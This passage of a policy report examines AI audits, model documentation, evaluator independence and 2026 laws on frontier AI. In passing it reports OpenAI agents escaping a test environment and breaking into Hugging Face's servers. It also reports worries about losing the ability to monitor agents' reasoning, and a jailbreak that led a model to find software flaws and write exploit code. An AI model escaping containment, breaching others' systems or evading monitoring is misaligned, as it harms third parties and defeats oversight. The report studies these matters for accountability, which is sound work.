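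Outsiders, however, could check much less of the work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked showing others how to go faster.

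That argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because a faster race would increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any evidence about rapid progress, and the company that decides whether it applies benefits from the secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A second group of auditors with the same access could also check the first group's reasoning without making the evidence public.

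### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the older terms and did not have this access.

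UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't block METR's reports and can ask it to remove only information in defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

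These terms would improve several entries on the card for the October review, starting with access and the veto. With this access, METR could probably carry out something close to an AAL-2 audit, because it could compare the company's statements with internal records and ask the people involved. The audit would still fall far short of AAL-4, since the company's employees can also fail to notice a deception.

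Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that it falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners, and that access for groups like METR still depends on company policy. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. One co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed the offer, said that none of its employees held Anthropic equity at the time, and now requires anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the work. Sharing an office for months is likely to lead to more offers, so METR should report them, and any withdrawals, each time it publishes.

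## Why organisations adopt these practices slowly

Most people who build AI systems at companies now accept that somebody should test and document them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of such people, published between 2019 and August 2025. Awareness of the need for this work grew over that period, and some companies created specialist jobs. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave the work lower priority than other AI development. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of which obstacles staff report than of how much each one matters.

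### Time and reward

Writing a model card takes a team hours before launch, while most of the benefit goes to people the team will probably never hear from.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 people who build software with such models. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. They gave these reasons for leaving documentation incomplete:

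| Obstacle | Publishers who meet it always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 64% |
| Technical complexity of recording every detail | 38% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe to disclose | 18% |
| Secrecy about the training data | 13% |
| Worry about helping competitors | 13% |

The percentages imply that 39 people answered this question, so 13% is five people. Only about one in 14 invited publishers took part, and people who neglect documentation may have been less likely to reply.

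Publishers who cite "time pressure" for not writing basic model cards probably mean that nothing bad happens if they skip them. Most of these publishers release between one and five models a year. When Liang and colleagues added cards to models on Hugging Face, each card took about 40 minutes, so five would take a little over three hours. Running new tests takes far longer.

In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 38% of users called documentation critical when choosing a model, and some said they gave up on a model if they couldn't find the information. A quarter of publishers see little demand for documentation, perhaps because some users switch to another model without complaining.

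Large developers can afford technical writers, but they also face more pressure to launch. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. The company called the first release experimental, but people outside Google were already using the model. A rule requiring a model card at launch would have to cover previews and experimental versions, or companies would relabel their launches to avoid it.

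Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2018 to 2022 often described documentation as missing, partly because staff had no incentive to write it. Several recent studies describe companies where good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets. This is an improvement, but a target that counts finished documents rewards staff for finishing them regardless of quality. Managers could instead check whether another team was able to use the model without help from the person who wrote its model card. Staff also told researchers that they struggled to keep documents current when the model changed every few weeks, and a target met at launch doesn't address this problem.

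### Confidentiality and liability

An honest account of a model's weaknesses and training can help attackers, competitors and people who sue the developer. Suppose a firm's risk file notes that its recruitment software rejects too many older applicants, and the firm launches it anyway. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use the file to show that the firm knew. Without the note, the case would be harder to prove, so a cautious legal department may conclude that staff should write less.

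It's difficult to say how often companies stay quiet for legal reasons, because they seldom announce it. Secrecy ranked low in Ajibode and colleagues' survey, but many respondents were researchers or people adapting existing models, with few trade secrets to protect. Leading developers have more to protect, and they also have reason to worry about lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

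Tiered documents, with a short public version and a full one for auditors, work reasonably well for keeping sensitive details from attackers and competitors. They do little to reduce the risk from lawsuits, since a court can order the company to hand over the full version.

Liability can also push companies towards audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that a publicly traded company could face shareholder lawsuits or prosecution if it had no auditors and a safety failure then caused its share price to fall. Corporate customers and insurers might also demand audits. However, insurers will find it difficult to set a price, because they lack the records of millions of separate accidents that car insurers have, and a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie, whose funding proposal comes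 up below, argue that insurance will only work as an incentive if the law clearly assigns responsibility for the harm.

How the law treats written warnings would affect whether staff write them and whether companies act on them. If a warning always counts against the company, staff will stop writing them. If it never does, a company can record a danger, launch anyway and feel covered. Courts could treat a warning followed by a fix as evidence of care, and an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness.

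### Divided responsibility

Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software firm. The firm built it on a model that somebody had fine-tuned from another company's base model, which that company had trained on a public dataset. The hospital assumes that the firm tested the assistant for bias. The firm assumes that the model's developer did, and the developer trusts the dataset's filters. Each has a sensible reason not to repeat work that somebody else was better placed to do, but it's possible that nobody did it.

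Ajibode and colleagues' survey suggests that a model's ancestry is often hard to trace. Only 28% of publishers and 31% of users had managed to trace it beyond the immediate parent. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40% of publishers and 45% of users. To check a base model, 60% of publishers relied on labels and model cards on the hosting site, while 24% examined the model themselves. Publishers therefore often rely on other people's incomplete documentation when they write their own.

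Deng and colleagues report that inside companies, too, it is often unclear who is responsible for the documentation. In the early studies, fairness testing sometimes depended on a developer happening to notice a problem.

Many users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues wanted publishers to be required to declare which models theirs were built from. An AI bill of materials goes further. It is a machine-readable list of a system's components, similar to the lists that software companies already keep. Few organisations have adopted it, partly because it is hard to compile when information about the older models doesn't exist. Even a complete list would identify the base model in a hospital's AI assistant but not whether anybody had tested that model on patients.

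It would help if every document included a short list of what its authors did not check. If a developer writes "we did not test this model in Spanish", the software firm knows that it has to do that testing itself. The list takes almost no effort to write, but a cautious legal department might object to it more than to anything else in the document.

### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

AI companies usually choose their auditors and decide what the auditors may see, and they sometimes pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview (2026) whether an auditor who published an unfavourable report would lose business. That risk might lead even an honest auditor to soften a sentence or leave an awkward test for the next contract.

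Financial auditors also face conflicts of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. It also cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias results in management's favour.

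AI auditors are, if anything, in a weaker position than the comparison with financial auditors suggests. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so it can replace a strict auditor but can't go without one, and any replacement will expect to see the books. Most AI developers can still refuse evaluators or set the terms of their access.

OpenAI's first programme for evaluators who work inside the company shows how much those terms matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic had made the same promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, covers pilots with four organisations. Goodfire, the only one not mentioned earlier in this report, studies the internal workings of models.

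| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Four months. OpenAI selects the staff it can interview, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access", not defined further. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
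| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks on site. It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that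 assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them, but says they fall short of Altman's promise. This is a fair summary. Depending on the project, the assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than outsiders had in 2024. But a company that picks the interviewees can keep assessors away from engineers who have doubts.

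The most popular remedy is to change who pays evaluators. METR took no payment from OpenAI when it investigated a serious incident there in the summer. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. It is funding the work directly because it considers it urgent, but said in a company blog post that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. A fixed fee would meet the payment condition, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to soften its findings.

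Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would cut this link. Leading AI companies would each pay in about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and accredit, select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies are a precedent. They began when business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after an explosion at a brewery in 1865.

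The fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, and the sums are small for these companies. But if contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a harsh report, and the others might then ask why they should continue. The fund also wouldn't control access, so it could send an excellent assessor to a company that lets them see very little.

Funding from elsewhere has drawn its own criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations are closely connected. They have grown with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has made AI risk a priority, and several of them share the same people. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports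 that others have attacked evaluators over the same ties.

These links don't show that any particular finding is wrong. METR agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which would be unlikely if the funders' views made evaluators exaggerate danger. But evaluators who share funders and friends may share blind spots, such as paying more attention to rogue AI than to a benefits system that rejects the wrong people. A pooled fund could help if it deliberately paid for people with different concerns.

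### Too few evaluators

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* puts the combined staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at more than 11,000, or over 200 for every METR employee.

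The companies' safety teams are also small, according to Mint's figures. A business intelligence firm searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 373 people at the four companies who worked full time on safety, about 3% of the total. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said this was too low but wouldn't supply their own numbers. Anthropic argued that safety is part of many jobs there, which is plausible but makes its claim impossible to check from outside.

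METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how a shortage of people affects an audit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they spent two days on site at first and six in the end, and had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, added that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. The report was still valuable because it revealed the scale of the attack, but a brief investigation that relies on such agents could easily miss something.

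At METR, at least, a shortage of qualified people may now be a tighter constraint than money. Auditors need to understand both machine learning and how organisations go wrong, and Kahn reports that the few people who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing, suggests building teams from several professions, such as an accountant, a security tester, an AI safety researcher and an academic. This would widen the pool quickly, although each team would still need somebody who understands how the model was trained. Large consulting firms could supply more people than any non-profit but, like Arthur Andersen, they have many other clients to please.

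### Fear of speaking

Auditors depend on staff who are willing to speak openly to them. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety committees. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators.

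Two of the three linked their dismissal to those evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that he was told, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, the third researcher, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, which she could still access from earlier work (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

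OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

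Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, since OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private. The effect on the remaining staff may be much the same either way, because they can't tell which conversations are safe. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said former colleagues worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. An engineer with that worry will answer an evaluator's questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

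Companies can reduce employees' fear of talking to evaluators by writing down, before an audit starts, what staff may say, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. OpenAI's protocol for the new pilots has a section on discussions with employees. Under Apollo's terms, however, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects trade secrets but will deter worried employees. Anthropic's instruction to staff to treat METR's team like colleagues is better, though its value will depend on how the first employee who tells METR something embarrassing is treated.

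### Box-ticking

When a company or hosting site requires a form, somebody usually checks that it's complete, and the easiest way to complete a form is to copy one. As a result, tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face have the same risk section. One user told Ajibode and colleagues that making model cards compulsory would be a "small step" with a large benefit. A requirement would fill the empty pages, but mostly with template text unless somebody read the completed cards.

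People can also use better tools than a form superficially. One of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, and used the ones they picked to justify their model. Companies in finance, recruitment and health care often had a formal requirement to test for fairness but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. A lack of expertise came up in more than 120 of the 161 studies, so some box-ticking is probably due to confusion rather than cynicism.

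Training would help, and so would letting teams adapt the form. In a 2024 study, data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their work and built them into tools they already used, whereas earlier checklists had mostly gone unused. But teams that can rewrite the questions can also drop the awkward ones, and outsiders can't easily compare the results. A company could require every team to answer the same few questions, let each team adapt the rest, and have someone from another department check a handful of answers against the evidence each month.

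### The case for starting imperfectly

Some of this slowness might be reasonable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that nuclear and drug regulators assess a limited set of risks with methods that took a long time to develop. AI risks are broader and vaguer, and mature methods for them could take decades. Detailed requirements now might lock in bad methods, while waiting for good ones would leave the risks unmanaged. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to develop risk management like a software product, by releasing a rough version early, finding its faults and improving it. Google DeepMind took this approach when it published its first safety framework in 2024 and called it exploratory. On this view, critics should focus less on such documents' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the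 questions they listed as open.

The history of documentation somewhat supports this argument. Deng and colleagues describe fairness testing and documentation going from improvised to fairly routine within about five years, when few laws on AI required either. Insisting on perfect datasheets in 2018 might have led organisations to produce none.

But the same review suggests that legal requirements speed up adoption. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of these issues and often mentioned EU law as the reason. Privacy, which had the strongest laws behind it, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns.

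Learning from mistakes also requires mistakes that a company can undo, and a developer cannot undo publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Companies now have more to learn from than they did when Karnofsky wrote in December 2024, because evaluators have since investigated real break-ins by AI agents.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest for methods, such as estimating the chance that a model helps somebody build a weapon. It is much weaker for plain facts, such as who paid the testers and how many days they had, so there is little reason to wait before requiring companies to state them.

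## Laws and agreements that require audits and documents

Several governments have begun to require some of this information, mostly from the few companies that train the largest models. Two of the measures below, the White House agreement and the federal testing programme, are voluntary. New York City's law applies to employers, not AI developers.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must write or have checked | When | Who sees it | Penalty |
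|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers who offer one in the EU | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Regulators on request; those companies; the public gets the summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
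| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable models | All of the above, plus tests, a risk assessment, security measures and incident reports | By the time the model goes on the EU market, then continuously | The Commission's AI Office | As above |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties need revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | Report at or before release; incidents within 15 days | The public; a state office for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
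| New York RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, incident reports | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public; a state office for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | From 2027; audits from 2028 | The public for the framework; the auditor | Civil penalties |
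| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The company's board | None |
| Federal testing | Developers who volunteer | Hacking ability, against classified tests | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The government | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | A bias audit by an independent auditor | Within the year before use | The public gets a summary | $500, then up to $1,500 for repeats |

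### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before the duties began.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. It includes a Model Documentation Form, similar to a model card but written mainly for officials. The developer records the model's size, licence, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The form marks each item as meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Regulators get their part only if they ask for it, so developers have a good reason to fill in the form, though regulators may never read it.

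The Code is much stricter about models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the risks and test results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer should send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. This is the closest that any of these laws comes to requiring a pre-release audit file, but the developer can launch the model without waiting for the Office to reply.

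NPR reported that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. The Code commits signatories to use independent external evaluators for these models, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. Signing the Code is optional. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter, though both still have to comply with the Act.

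The Act makes it harder for developers to justify missing documentation by saying that nobody asks for it. Disclosing trade secrets to a regulator bound by confidentiality is also safer than disclosing them to the public. The Act only partly settles who is responsible when one company adapts another's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The Act also leaves developers to choose and pay their evaluators.

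### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, these developers must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far third-party evaluators were involved, even if they weren't involved at all. The report doesn't have to disclose how many days the evaluators had or who could veto their findings, details that Staufer and colleagues found missing from most evaluation reports.

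The law handles secrecy fairly well. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it probably would not have helped an OpenAI researcher who got into trouble for talking to METR.

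New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires large developers to register with the state.

Fines under these laws are small for the companies they cover. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU. In California it would be $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes' revenue. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits are probably stronger incentives, but they also give legal departments reasons to keep published frameworks vague.

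Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates would change this. The Illinois law should help, because a developer that must be audited can't reject every auditor.

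An annual audit would examine some models months after their public release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had submitted its next major model, Astra, for government review by September.

Congress could also override these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that states were still passing rules for frontier models while a bipartisan House draft would temporarily block some of them. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), that draft would itself require third-party audits. It would block state laws on model development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. EY considered it unlikely that Congress would pass any sweeping AI law in 2026.

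### How New York City's audit mandate failed

New York City has enforced an audit mandate since July 2023, and its experience is the best available evidence of what may happen in Illinois. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

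The auditor's main task is arithmetic. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the "impact ratio" for women is

15% ÷ 20% = 0.75.

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would comply with Local Law 144 but might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

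For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. They couldn't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. An employer can therefore argue that a recruiter also reads the applications, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that's true. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to make this argument, because publishing the ratio risks a lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

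Those findings are more than two years old, but a later official review found that enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had checked the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools didn't reach the right department. Relying on complaints was a poor choice in any case, since rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

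The Illinois law partly avoids the first problem, because outsiders can estimate a company's revenue much more easily than they can tell how a recruiter weighs a score. Illinois still needs officials who look for missing audits without waiting for complaints. It also needs a written standard for what an auditor has to examine, because without one a company could buy the narrowest audit that satisfies the law.

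### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

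The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives both sets of findings and ensures that problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that he described the approach as "self-policing".

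The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are supposed to have what the White House calls "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

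The accord makes outside audits normal for companies that could previously refuse them, and a board committee means bad findings can be reported to someone besides the launch team. These are real gains, but the accord doesn't address who pays the auditor or how much the auditor can see. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Nor does it appear to define "independent", and NPR found that Accenture, which is evaluating Anthropic's safeguards, also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

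Six companies had only four weeks to hire auditors from a field that is already short of people. Some will probably turn to large consulting firms, or sign a contract in December and work out the scope later. The companies could make the audits more useful by publishing the scope, the auditors' access and the completion date when they announce the hire.

### Federal testing before release

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued that CAISI's description of itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government is strange for an independent evaluator, and that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

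On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but public release could come later than release to those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

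Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement by another route. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. His letter relied on export-control law, according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

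The dispute was about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5, which led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. The administration said Anthropic had reacted badly when officials raised the problem. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

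The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which CAISI tested and endorsed. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*.

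While Fable 5 was still offline, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear each customer. OpenAI sent officials a list and got feedback on it, but the criteria were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It released the model broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

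### No public standard for passing

The main criticism of this process is that nobody outside it knows what a model has to do to pass. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months, so an open-ended delay is expensive. The writer, a former White House staffer, has an interest in the outcome through a tie to OpenAI, but the Fable 5 case supports the argument. If the source close to Anthropic is right, the government approved the model and then forced it offline within days, without publishing a rule that it had broken.

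The government finished its framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or disclose which companies had taken part. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to release the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

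There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't apply to the pass mark, the list of risks covered or the name of the official who decides. A public standard would also have to settle questions that the Fable 5 dispute left open, including whether a bypass counts if weaker public models can do the same thing without one, and how often a filter may fail. Even the new filter's 99% success rate may not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which would be a useful start.

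Federal testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract, but they still need the developer to give them access. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cites a New York Times report that Meta was the only leading developer not giving the government early access. The tests cover only hacking ability, so a model could pass and still leak personal data or give bad medical advice. Nobody has to publish the results, so a hospital choosing a model may never see them.

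### Datasets and research artefacts

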